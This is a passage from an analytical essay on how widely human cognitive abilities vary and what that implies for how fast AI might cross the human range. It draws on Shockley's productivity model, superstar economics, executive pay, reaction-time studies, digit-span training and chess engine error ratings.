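Evolution gives a reason to expect many broken pieces. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them. The amount of variation settles where the two balance, which depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence and the harm done by an average mutation. It doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. If wide variation is 90 percent likely whether intelligence is hard or easy to build, observing it isn't evidence for either. The one exception Grace allows is that the harm from a single mutation might be closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

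This caveat weakens the arguments on both sides, because neither the similarity of human brains nor tenfold differences in performance show how quickly AI will cross the human range. The similarity of brains also doesn't show that the range is narrow. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the best runners are far better than the worst. The decades that AI spent on board games are better evidence because they are a direct measure of machine progress.

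One commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* predicts that AI will take a long time to cross the human range. The commenter argues that the peak of human ability is far above current AI, and that mutations spread people from that peak all the way down to zero. But the prediction depends on how high the peak is and how fast AI improves, and mutations don't determine either.

AI Impacts thinks that knowing more about the causes of human variation would help. If people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest scaling up an AI system brings large gains. If human intelligence were rising rapidly because of improvements to the brain's architecture, such improvements would probably not be too hard to find.

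## The view that small differences in ability become large differences in results

The narrow and wide views could both be right about the same people. Yudkowsky wants to measure whatever in the brain produces accomplishments, while AI Impacts mostly compares the accomplishments. On a third view, people's abilities are fairly close together, but small differences in ability become large differences in results. This requires a mechanism, and physicists and economists have proposed several. Some magnify differences in output, and others magnify only differences in pay.

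### Eight hurdles to a published paper

William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, wanted to know why researchers in the same laboratory differed so much in productivity. His 1957 paper *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* used counts of publications and patents from Bell Laboratories and other research institutions. As the ecologist Brian McGill summarises it in his blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, productivity followed a log-normal distribution, with most researchers producing little and a few producing a great deal. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from this kind of data, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction of the staff wrote a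 major share of the papers.

Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. knowing when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. being determined enough to submit the paper
8. persisting with the changes that a journal asks for

If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of the eight hurdles will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, which is far more than the tenfold gaps that AI Impacts cites.

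The model predicts much more inequality if the eight skills are closely related than if they are independent. Suppose each skill follows a log-normal distribution, and about one researcher in six is at least 50 percent above the median on any given skill. If the skills are independent, only about one in 2.5 million would reach that level on all eight. But about one in 430 would still reach 26 times the median output, because exceptional strength in some skills can make up for ordinary ability in others. If the skills are perfectly correlated, about one in six would reach that output. We can't tell from Shockley's counts of finished papers how closely the skills are related.

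The model also limits how large the gap can be, because nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100 percent of the time. A researcher can be 50 percent better than a colleague at every hurdle only if the colleague's chance of clearing each one is at most two-thirds. A colleague with a two-thirds chance finishes about one project in 26, while the better researcher finishes every project. If the colleague clears each hurdle 90 percent of the time, even a perfect researcher publishes only 2.3 times as much. Multiplication therefore produces enormous gaps only when ordinary people often fail at individual hurdles.

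Because the chances multiply, a researcher who is very unlikely to clear one hurdle is very unlikely to succeed, however good they are at the others. McGill concludes that it is better to be moderately good at everything than brilliant at some things and terrible at others. Several of his readers objected that researchers can collaborate. Someone with good ideas who can't write can find a co-author who can, and social skill may partly make up for weakness in all the other skills. Others pointed out that cumulative advantage would produce the same skewed distribution even if skills didn't multiply. McGill conceded that this might be the true answer but found the hurdles model "more hopeful and personally useful", which isn't evidence that it is correct.

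Shockley offered another explanation, based on how many ideas a person can connect at once. If an invention requires four ideas, someone who can keep exactly four in mind has one combination to try, while someone who can keep seven in mind has 35. Capacity here is a count of ideas, so the two differences can be compared directly. The second person has less than twice the capacity but 35 times as many combinations.

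These researchers' pay varied much less than their output. According to McGill's summary, the best researcher was likely to earn only 50 to 100 percent more than the average one but produced at least ten times as much. Shockley concluded that a laboratory should hire the most productive people even at double the usual salary, because each paper would then cost about a fifth as much.

### Why a slightly better singer can earn far more

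In many markets pay is more unequal than talent. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how this could happen. He concluded that rewards can be convex in talent, meaning that each step up in talent adds more to a performer's income than the step before.

Part of his explanation is that a worse performer is a poor substitute for a better one. Hearing several mediocre singers in succession does not add up to one outstanding performance. For example, a listener might value an evening of music at £5 for each point of the singer's quality, while going out costs £40 in time and travel. An evening with a singer of quality 10 is worth £50, so the listener will pay up to £10 for a ticket. An evening with a singer of quality 11 is worth £55, so the listener will pay up to £15. The second singer is 10 percent better but can charge 50 percent more, because going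 out costs the listener the same £40 either way.

Cheap reproduction explains the rest. A surgeon has to operate again for every new patient, but a singer can record an album once and sell it to millions. How much this adds depends on how fast the cost of reaching one more listener rises with the size of the audience. If it rises in proportion to the audience, the singer with the 50 percent higher price will find it worthwhile to serve 50 percent more people, and her revenue will be 1.5², or 2.25, times as high. If it rises only with the fifth root of the audience, she will serve 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times as many people and take 11.4 times the revenue, even though her voice is only 10 percent better.

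Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's model doesn't need poor substitutes to make total earnings convex, because more talented people also produce more. In the example, if the better singer could charge only 10 percent more, she would still serve 61 percent more people in the cheap-reproduction case and take in 77 percent more revenue. Poor substitutes make the effect much larger, but audience size can account for most of the difference in revenue.

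Rosen's theory shows that small differences in talent could be enough to create stars. It doesn't show that the differences are small, because nobody can measure precisely how good a singer is. Moshe Adler, in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), notes that economists disagree about how talent and success in the arts are related. Rosen thought that stars are more talented than less successful artists, but by much less than their success suggests. Adler had proposed in 1985 that a star need not be more talented at all. In his theory, people enjoy music more when they know an artist's work and can discuss it with friends, so they benefit from choosing an artist others already know. One of several equally good singers can then become a star because a few more people happened to hear her first.

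### Chief executives and the size of their firms

A single decision by a chief executive can affect an entire company. Gabaix and Landier model this in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In the simplest version, a chief executive with talent T raises the value of a firm of size S by C × S × T, where C is a constant. The same talent is therefore worth more in a larger firm.

Suppose one candidate would add 0.1 percent more to a firm's value than another. The better candidate is worth an extra $100 million to a firm valued at $100 billion, but only $10 million to a firm valued at $10 billion. The larger firm can outbid the smaller one, so the best executive ends up at the largest firm, the second best at the second largest, and so on. At each step up this ranking, pay rises by the small gap in talent multiplied by the size of the firm bidding.

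The best chief executives differ very little in talent. If a firm replaced the 250th-best chief executive with the best one, its value would rise by only 0.016 percent, yet the best one earns over 500 percent more. The pay gap follows from two regularities. The largest firm is about n times the size of the nth largest, so it is about 250 times the size of the 250th largest. Pay rises roughly with the cube root of firm size, so the chief executive of the largest firm earns about 6.3 times as much, or 530 percent more. Paying this much can be rational for a huge firm, because 0.016 percent of a $500 billion company is $80 million.

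The 0.016 percent figure is weaker evidence for the third view than it looks, because Gabaix and Landier didn't measure the executives' talent. They inferred it from pay and firm size, assuming that firms compete freely and pay people what they are worth. If that assumption is wrong, the figure is wrong too. The figure also compares the best chief executives only with one another, which is an extreme case of range restriction, so it doesn't show how well a randomly chosen adult would run the firm. And it is a share of the firm's entire value, including factories and brands that would survive most changes of management, so one executive could be much better at the job than another and still change that total very little.

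The assumption about pay has some support. Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest American firms rose about sixfold after inflation, and so did the pay of their chief executives. The model predicts this even if nobody became more talented. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, later checked the years 2004 to 2011, which the original study had not covered. From 2007 to 2009, firm value fell by 17 percent and pay by 28 percent. From 2009 to 2011, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. The theory fits the new data fairly well, although other effects of a stock market crash might also reduce executives' pay.

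The basic model fits the earlier period from 1936 to 1970 badly, because executive pay hardly changed although large firms grew. Gabaix and Landier suggest that the supply of qualified people may have grown, that unions or social norms may have held pay down, or that companies may have promoted their own staff instead of competing for outsiders. They don't settle on an explanation, and they say the model doesn't apply to that period without changes.

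The main rival explanation is "skimming", in which executives use weak boards and obscure stock options to overpay themselves. Gabaix and Landier find this implausible because, taken literally, it would mean the average chief executive steals about 80 percent of his pay, since most of that pay comes from increases after 1980. They also find that a large deterioration in corporate governance, of two standard deviations on a commonly used index, is associated with only 11.4 percent more pay. But the index is a noisy measure, which tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. Their own model also allows overpayment to spread, because if a few badly run firms pay too much, well-run ones have to match them to keep their executives.

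If firm size is a proxy for talent, pay should depend more on size where executives can easily take their skills to another firm. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* tests this more directly, finds very little evidence of it, and concludes that firm size may be a proxy for something unrelated to talent. So the pay gaps are real, but it is uncertain how much of them comes from ability.

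### Prizes for finishing first

A firm may also have reasons to make people's pay differ far more than their contributions do. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen described one in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They noted that a vice-president's salary might triple on the day he becomes president, though his skills can hardly have tripled in a day. They explained the president's salary as a prize that mainly affects the people still trying to win it.

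In the simplest case, two equally able workers compete for one promotion, which goes to the one with the higher output. Output depends on effort and luck. Suppose one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and the winner earns $100,000 more than the loser. That unit raises the worker's expected earnings by $2,000, so each worker keeps adding effort until the fatigue and lost leisure from another unit would outweigh that gain. If luck matters more and a unit of effort adds only 1 percentage point, the firm has to double the pay gap to get the same effort from them.

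In a tournament between two equally able workers who try equally hard, luck decides which of them is paid much more. A large gap in pay can therefore exist without any difference in ability, and it can be largest where luck matters most. Tournament theory is about motivating people, and there is some evidence that prizes do so. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, found that professional golfers played better when the prizes were larger.

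Small differences in athletic performance can also lead to large differences in prize money. Bryson DeChambeau won golf's 2024 US Open with 274 strokes over four rounds, one fewer than Rory McIlroy. He took 0.4 percent fewer strokes and earned 85 percent more, $4.3 million compared with McIlroy's $2.32 million. At that year's Olympics, Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres by five thousandths of a second, or 0.05 percent of his time. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, paid $50,000 to each gold medallist and nothing to the runners-up.

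These comparisons exaggerate how much a contest magnifies ability, because luck also affects any single result. Suppose one golfer is better than another by a quarter of a stroke per round, or one stroke over a four-round tournament, and each golfer's score in a round has a standard deviation of 3 strokes. The difference between their tournament totals then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 strokes, and the better golfer finishes ahead only about 55 percent of the time. If the two always finished first and second and received the 2024 prizes, the better golfer would average about $3.40 million and the other $3.22 million, a difference of 6 percent.

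A 0.4 percent advantage in skill has become a 6 percent advantage in average earnings, which is still a considerable magnification. The rest of the 85 percent gap comes from magnified luck. Some of that luck averages out over a career, but the difference between the winner's cheque and the runner-up's is mostly luck.

### A music market run eight times

Talent is hard to separate from luck in real markets because each market runs only once. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by creating their own. Their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

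Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their downloads gave an estimate of each song's appeal when people chose independently. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and drew listeners from the same population, so differences between them had to come from chance and from people influencing one another.

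Popularity was more unequal in the worlds with visible counts than among people choosing independently. It was also less predictable, since a song could be a hit in one world and do badly in another. In a later version, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity to make the counts more prominent, and both effects grew stronger. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of the 48 songs among people choosing independently but came first in one world and 40th in another.

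The best songs still rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between. This supports part of Rosen's account, because better songs had an advantage, and part of Adler's, because early luck turned some of the others into stars. The downloads were free and the bands were unknown, so the experiment doesn't show how much quality and luck each matter in the music industry, where record companies advertise and listeners already have favourites.

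In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then showed new participants the popularity ranking upside down, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered over time, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Popularity can mislead people for a long time, but what they hear still affects their choices.

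### One model in two units

The third view faces a serious objection when it is applied to intelligence. In one theory, a great physicist is only slightly more intelligent than an ordinary one, but discoveries rise very steeply with intelligence. In another, the great physicist is vastly more intelligent, and discoveries rise in proportion to intelligence. These theories may be the same claim expressed in different units of intelligence.

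Suppose an ordinary physicist's ability is 10, a great one's is 12, and discoveries are proportional to the twentieth power of ability. The great physicist will then make 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as many discoveries. If we instead define "talent" as the twentieth power of ability, the great physicist has about 38 times as much talent, and discoveries are proportional to talent. Both versions give the same predictions for every physicist, so no record of discoveries could favour one over the other.

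An earthquake of magnitude 7 releases about 32 times as much energy as one of magnitude 6. We could say that the two differ by one step and that energy rises steeply with magnitude, or that one is 32 times as big as the other. Seismologists don't argue about which is correct, because magnitude and energy both have agreed definitions. Intelligence has no such definition, so the claim that small differences in intelligence have large effects means almost nothing until someone says how to measure those differences.

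The objection doesn't refute every example of magnification, because golf strokes, seconds and the chances of clearing Shockley's hurdles all have fixed units. When one golfer takes 0.4 percent fewer strokes than another, their prize money differs by more than 0.4 percent, and prize money is a result of golfing ability rather than a measure of it. The objection is strongest for general intelligence and fairly weak for skills that people can measure separately from their results.

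A change of units also can't explain why the same abilities lead to different results under different arrangements. In the music experiment, the inequality of the songs' success changed even though the songs stayed the same. Any fixed conversion from appeal to downloads would have given the same spread every time. Similarly, if singers' incomes became more unequal after the invention of recording while their voices stayed the same, the extra inequality would come from the market. A researcher could test Shockley's model this way by giving weak writers a good editor. If a large part of the gap in publications disappeared, that would be evidence that multiplication had produced it.

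Neither theory about the physicists includes luck, which repeating the contest helps to identify. Suppose a dozen equally good scientists each try a different approach to a problem, and only one approach works. The scientist who chose it will look far superior to the other eleven. If the difference was luck, the winner should be no more likely than the others to solve the next problem, apart from any advantage in money or reputation from the first success. A scientist who keeps winning more often than such advantages would explain probably has more ability.

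These tests can only show how much a particular arrangement enlarges an already measured difference, not how far apart two people are in general intelligence.

### Ability, output and reward in AI

The unit used to measure ability matters less than it seems for how long an AI system takes to go from passing a weak researcher to passing a top one. If all three work on the same tasks, the system passes each researcher on a particular date. Replacing ability with its twentieth power changes neither date, because the ranking at any given time stays the same.

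The unit of measurement can affect predictions of when an AI system that has matched a weaker researcher will match a stronger one. If the stronger researcher is 50 percent better on each of Shockley's eight factors, and the system improves by 5 percent a year on every factor, it will catch up in 8.3 years. Measured in papers, the stronger researcher's output is 26 times the weaker one's and the system's output grows by 48 percent a year, which also gives 8.3 years. But a forecaster who expects output to rise each year by the first year's number of extra papers, rather than by the same percentage, will predict 52 years.

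AI can also overtake people in output at a different date than in ability. Suppose an AI system succeeds at one research project in 1,000, while a top scientist succeeds at one in two. The scientist is far more able, but if the system can make 100,000 attempts in the time the scientist needs for ten, it finishes 100 projects to the scientist's five. This advantage matters only if somebody can tell the 100 successes from the 99,900 failures, and if many modest results are worth as much as a few important ones. Rosen's point about mediocre singers applies here too, since a thousand competent papers may be no substitute for general relativity.

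Shockley's model is another reason to distinguish ability from output. A system that was twice as good as an ordinary researcher on seven of the factors but one hundredth as good on the eighth would have 2⁷ × 0.01, or 1.28, times the researcher's output. If its developers then raised the eighth factor to the ordinary level, its output would rise to 128 times the researcher's. A person might achieve much the same result sooner by doing the eighth part for the system. Output could therefore stay in the human range for years after most of the underlying abilities had passed it, and then rise above it very quickly.

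Ability on a stated task is the best measure for judging when AI passes the best human at that task. Output matters more for judging how fast AI speeds up research or replaces workers. Reward is the least useful guide to either question, because it depends so much on rank, scarcity and the size of the market. If only one company had an AI system that translated slightly better than every human, it could copy the system cheaply and take most of the market. If a second company had an equally good system, competition could push the price down towards the cost of running the systems, and both companies might earn very little.

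## How much people differ on simple mental tasks

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but psychologists score elementary cognitive tasks, which are very simple mental tasks, in seconds or items recalled. Ratios between people's scores on these tasks are therefore meaningful. If people's abilities are as close together as the narrow view implies, their scores should be too.

### How the tasks work

Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to press a button when a signal appears. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, measured it using a portable box with a small screen and five buttons. Participants rested a finger on the button marked 0 and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. The wait before each zero varied randomly between one and three seconds, which made the signal hard to anticipate. After eight practice trials, each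 person's score was their average time over 20 test trials.

A four-choice reaction time test adds a decision. The person rests two fingers of each hand on buttons marked 1 to 4 and, in each of 40 test trials, presses the button that matches the number shown.

Inspection time doesn't depend on how fast a person moves their hand, because they can take as long as they like to answer. Two lines of different lengths flash on a screen, and a pattern then covers them. The tester shortens the flash until the person can no longer reliably tell which line was longer. The score is the shortest flash at which they can still reliably tell.

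Digit span is the longest string of digits that someone can repeat after hearing or seeing it once. The test seems to have started with Jacobs in 1887, according to Young's *A Comparative Study of Audito-Vocal Digit Spans*. In a harder version, people repeat the digits backwards. Other tests of working-memory capacity, which is how much information someone can keep in mind while using it, add a second task, such as checking a sum or reading a sentence before each new word to remember. The score is the number of words recalled.

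### Wechsler's ratios

The best-known attempt to measure how much people differ on scales like these is *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935; new edition 1952). Wechsler was chief psychologist of the psychiatric division at Bellevue Hospital in New York. The psychologist William Stephenson (1936) reviewed the first edition and described its method in detail.

Wechsler reviewed about ninety studies, the smallest with some 200 people and the largest with nearly 100,000. For each capacity, he imagined 1,000 people ranked by score and divided the score of the 999th by the score of the 2nd. He left out the first and last person because errors are most likely at the extremes. He didn't use the standard deviation because very little of his data followed a normal curve. On a normal curve, the 2nd and 999th people would be about three standard deviations either side of the average.

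Stephenson gives these examples:

| Capacity | Ratio of the 999th person to the 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide breathed out per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a substitution code | 3.81 |

Six of the eleven ratios are below two and one is nearly four, so a popular summary of the book, that people at these extremes differ by a factor of two to three, roughly fits only some of the tasks, such as high jumping and card sorting. The highest ratio is for a substitution test, in which people learn a code. *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*, which describes a long-running study of ageing in Scotland, includes a modern test of this kind. People get a code that pairs numbers with symbols and fill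 in as many symbols as they can in two minutes.

Two of the ratios shouldn't be in the table, because IQ and everyday temperature scales have no true zero. The temperature ratio of 1.04 would fall below 1.01 if temperature were measured from absolute zero. Among these examples, only card sorting and the substitution test are mental tasks with a usable ratio.

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually believe. He also thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in output.

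Stephenson agreed that human capacities are less spread out than people imagine, but he thought Wechsler could have found very different facts if he had looked further. He cited an intelligence test that University College London gave to some 400 applicants a year, and put the 2nd and 999th scores at 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. The ratio should be larger among all adults, since they differ more in ability than university applicants do.

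He argued that a longer test would make the gap between the strongest and weakest candidates larger still. The difference in scores would grow, but the ratio might stay the same. If both candidates kept up their pace, a test twice as long would give them scores of 100 and 800, which is still eight to one. The ratio rises when the weaker candidate reaches questions they can't solve in the time allowed. An examiner can therefore produce almost any ratio by choosing harder or easier questions. This is much less of a problem in tests that use a button and a light.

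### Reaction times in a general population

Der and Deary tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, in three groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. They report the mean, the standard deviation and the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. They don't report Wechsler's ratio, but these figures are enough to estimate it.

A normal curve won't do for simple reaction time. The 30-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 74, so three standard deviations below the mean would be 68 milliseconds. Nobody was anywhere near that fast, and Der and Deary's data show a floor just above 200. A log-normal curve that starts at 166 milliseconds instead of zero matches the mean, standard deviation and skewness:

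time = 166 + 107 × e^(0.55Z), where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

Wechsler's two people are at Z = −2.97 and Z = 2.97, which gives 187 and 714 milliseconds. The slower person takes 3.8 times as long. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Age | Simple reaction time: mean (SD), milliseconds | Estimated ratio | Four-choice reaction time: mean (SD), milliseconds | Estimated ratio |
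|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 (74) | 3.8 | 539 (72) | 2.2 |
| 50 | 318 (97) | 4.8 | 623 (93) | 2.3 |
| 69 | 354 (112) | 5.3 | 729 (105) | 2.3 |

These are extrapolations, since no group had as many as 1,000 people. The choice ratios are close to Wechsler's figure for card sorting. Stephenson thought it striking that Wechsler's ratios increased with the complexity of the task, but here the simpler task has the larger ratio.

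Noise is probably part of the reason. The simple score is an average of only 20 presses, so if a lapse of attention made one press take two seconds, a 290-millisecond average would rise by 86 milliseconds. When people take the simple test twice, their averages correlate at 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the choice test. A correlation of 0.67 is usually taken to mean that about two-thirds of the variance in simple reaction time comes from stable differences between people. Removing the rest would reduce the standard deviation at age 30 from 74 to about 61 milliseconds and the ratio from 3.8 to about 3.1, if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

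The same people took a ten-minute intelligence test with 65 verbal and numerical questions. The 30-year-olds averaged 39 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10, so the range within two standard deviations of the mean is 19 to 59 answers, a ratio of 3.1. Over the same share of people, choice reaction times run from about 420 to 706 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.7. The same group can therefore look much more alike on one test than on another. The two tests differ in what they measure as well as in their units. At age 30 the correlation between choice reaction time and the intelligence test score was −0.44, so each accounts for only about 19 percent of the variance in the other, and people with similar reaction times could still differ widely in how well they reason.

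### What moves the ratio

All of these ratios depend on where the cut-offs are set. For simple reaction time at age 30, the ratio is 3.8 at Wechsler's cut-offs but only 2.1 between the slowest and fastest 5 percent. For choice reaction time, it falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Moving the cut-offs out to one person in a million would raise the ratio for choice reaction time to about 3.4, though a sample of 714 people is very weak evidence for that estimate.

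The measured range can depend heavily on who is included, as it does for height. AI Impacts gives a factor of about four between the tallest and shortest people, while Wechsler gives a ratio of 1.28. His figure comes from 96,239 American soldiers, and armies turn away very short recruits. Both figures can be right because they cover different groups of people.

*Age and sex differences in reaction time in adulthood* (2006), an earlier analysis of 7,130 British adults, found that simple reaction time slows little until about age 50, while choice reaction time slows throughout adulthood. In the Glasgow figures, the slow end of the range for choice reaction time at age 69 is 3.0 times the fast end at age 30, a wider gap than within any single age group.

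Disability is the hardest factor to handle. Someone who can't see the screen or press the button has no reaction time, and including them would make the ratio undefined. Surveys usually leave such people out without anyone deciding on a cut-off. *Reaction time and onset of psychological distress* explains that the British adults came from a survey that chose addresses from electoral rolls and interviewed people at home. The survey therefore had little chance of reaching people in hospitals and nursing homes. Of the 9,003 people interviewed, 7,414 agreed to the nurse's visit that included the reaction test.

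Der and Deary's sample lost people in a similar way. Of the 2,661 who took part, 465 (more than a sixth) are missing from the analysis. Some refused the intelligence test, and in other cases the interviewer thought conditions were unsuitable. We don't know how fast the missing people were, but if even a few of them were very slow, the true ratio at one in a thousand could be much higher than the estimates above.

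Scoring rules can also exclude extreme reaction times. *Association between Physical and Motor Fitness with Cognition in Children* describes a common computer version of the test that accepts simple reaction times only between 150 and 1,500 milliseconds. With those limits, no two people's averages can differ by more than a factor of ten.

Scoring speed instead of time leaves the ratio between the best and the worst unchanged. Someone who takes 3.8 times as long is also 3.8 times slower. But it changes where everyone else falls between them. Take the two extremes at age 30 and a third person with the average time:

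- In milliseconds, they score 187, 290 and 714. The average person is 103 from the fastest and 424 from the slowest.
- In responses per second, they score 5.3, 3.4 and 1.4. The average person is now about halfway between the other two.

So whether the average person is closer to the best or the worst can depend on an arbitrary choice, even on a scale with a true zero. This weakens arguments that the human range is wide because the median person is near the bottom of it.

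The 1960s study of the oddity problem has the same difficulty, because the relative size of the gaps depends on which of two valid units is used. The children were about as far from the monkeys as from the best humans in the number of trials they needed to learn a problem. But in problems learned per 1,000 trials, the monkeys scored 0.7, the children 1.3 and the best humans 7.2, so the gap between the children and the best humans was about nine times the gap between the children and the monkeys.

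### Training a memory from 7 digits to 79

The ratio of the highest to the lowest digit span in an ordinary group is similar to the ratios for reaction times. *Some Memory Span Test Problems* reports the results of a first-year psychology class in 1921. The average span was 8.2 digits, and the range was 5 to 12, a ratio of 2.4. When students recalled the digits backwards, their spans ranged from 4 to 10. Students are a selected group, so the ratio among all adults is probably higher.

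Practice can change a person's span far more than this. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon's *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) describes a subject whose span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice in the laboratory. His span grew elevenfold, while the best and worst students in the class differed by a factor of 2.4. The subject was Steve Faloon himself, and Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that he was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

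Faloon, a long-distance runner, turned groups of digits into running times. A runner can remember 3, 5, 8 as a mile in 3 minutes 58 seconds, which is one item instead of three. To explain the result, Chase and Ericsson propose that skilled people store information in long-term memory, label it with the current context and retrieve it fast enough to use it as working memory. The same explanation could apply outside the laboratory. Experts in mental arithmetic have digit spans two or three times as large as normal, and expert telegraphers could lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were receiving.

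One trained subject might have had an unusual, unnoticed gift, but *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* makes this less likely. It describes a training programme, based on Chase and Ericsson's theory, for two young adults with average spans. Both learned to repeat strings of 80 to 90 digits. These are still only a few people, all willing to do a lot of tedious practice, so their results don't show that everyone could do the same.

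Defenders of the narrow view can reply that Faloon learned a trick and that his underlying short-term memory stayed the same. Ericsson and Charness (1994) similarly write in *Expert Performance* that skills can "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Turkheimer points out that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now, and compares this to counting the suitcases in a car's boot instead of measuring how many it could hold. Wechsler's ratios therefore describe people with whatever practice they happened to have, and don't show how far apart the same people would be if everyone trained hard.

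The trick still counts toward the human range on a stated task, because the top performer is whoever does the task best by any method. That range runs from 5 digits for the weakest student in the 1921 class to 79 for Faloon after training, a factor of 16. Reaction time has much less room for improvement, since going from the average of 290 milliseconds at age 30 to the floor of about 200 would cut it by less than a third.

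A computer with enough memory to store 5 digits can usually store 79, so computers crossed the human range for digit span in almost no time, whether that range is measured as a factor of 2.4 or 16. Neither factor would have helped predict how long that would take.

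## How much chess moves improve with rating

By the Elo formula, a champion should score about 99,999 of every 100,000 points against a beginner rated 2,000 points lower. Ratings depend only on results, so they can't be used to determine whether the champion's moves are vastly better or only slightly better, with the difference building up over about forty moves in each game. Chess engines, programs that now play far better than any human, can be used to grade the moves themselves.

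### How an engine grades a move

A chess engine searches through the legal moves in a position, the possible replies, and so on to a set depth. It then scores each move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, where +100 is roughly an extra pawn in an otherwise level position. If the best move scores +30 and the player chooses one that scores −20, the centipawn loss is 50. The lowest possible loss is zero, when the player chooses the engine's highest-scoring move.

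Average centipawn loss is misleading once a player is winning easily. Suppose a player loses 10 centipawns on each of 30 moves, reaches a position worth +2,000, and then makes a safe, simple move that lowers it to +1,400. That one move nearly triples the player's average loss, from 10 to 29, even though the player is almost certain to win from either position.

Lichess deals with this by converting centipawns into winning chances. Its formula simplifies to

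winning chances = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A level position gives 50 percent, so a draw in effect counts as half a win. The same loss of 100 centipawns then has very different costs:

- From a level position, the player's chances fall from 50 percent to 40.9 percent, a loss of about 9 percentage points.
- From +800, they fall from 95.0 percent to 92.9 percent, a loss of about 2 points.

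This curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, so we can convert an advantage in pawns into rating points. Being a pawn ahead is worth as much as being rated 64 points higher. But Lichess fitted the curve to games between players rated 2,300, and a pawn is worth more to stronger players. In *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user on the site's forum pointed out that the documentation for Stockfish, the leading engine, has a much steeper curve. There, a one-pawn advantage means about a 50 percent chance of winning and almost no chance of losing, which gives an expected score of about 75 percent, equivalent to 191 rating points. How much a mistake lowers a player's expected score therefore depends on who is playing as well as on the position.

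### Average error from 1,600 to 2,700

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) examined how moves change with rating, using tournament games in which both players were rated within about 10 points of a round number, such as 2,500 or 2,600. It excluded the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 legal moves in each remaining position, looking 13 single moves deep. The computation was large for its day, covering more than 6,000 games and taking six to eight hours of processor time per game.

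Regan and Haworth found that people make larger errors the more one side is ahead, so they adjusted for this by counting an advantage of x pawns as ln(1 + x). Going from level to a pawn down counts as a loss of 0.69, while going from three pawns up to two pawns up counts as a loss of 0.29.

They then fitted a model of how likely players at each rating are to choose each available move. One parameter measures sensitivity, the ability to tell apart moves of similar value, and another measures consistency in avoiding bad moves. Consistency varied little with rating, but sensitivity improved a lot. Players rated 2,700 could distinguish differences in value about half as large as players rated 1,600 could.

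Players who meet strong opponents face harder positions, so simply comparing players' errors would be unfair. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) avoids this by using the fitted model to project how players at each level would do on one fixed set of positions from world championship events. The errors below are in adjusted pawns per move. The errors for ratings of 2,000 and lower come from applying Regan's conversion between errors and ratings in reverse, and the last column comes from the Elo formula.

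| Rating | Average error | Compared with 2,700 | Expected score of a 2,700-rated opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 0.057 | 1 | 50% |
| 2,500 | 0.069 | 1.2 times | 76% |
| 2,200 | 0.088 | 1.5 times | 94.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.108 | 1.9 times | 98.3% |
| 1,800 | 0.116 | 2.0 times | 99.4% |
| 1,600 | 0.130 | 2.3 times | 99.8% |

Chess players' results differ far more than the quality of their moves. A 1,600-rated player makes errors only 2.3 times as large as a 2,700-rated player's, but can expect to score about one point in 560 games against that player.

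Between 2,200 and 2,700, the errors lie close to a straight line:

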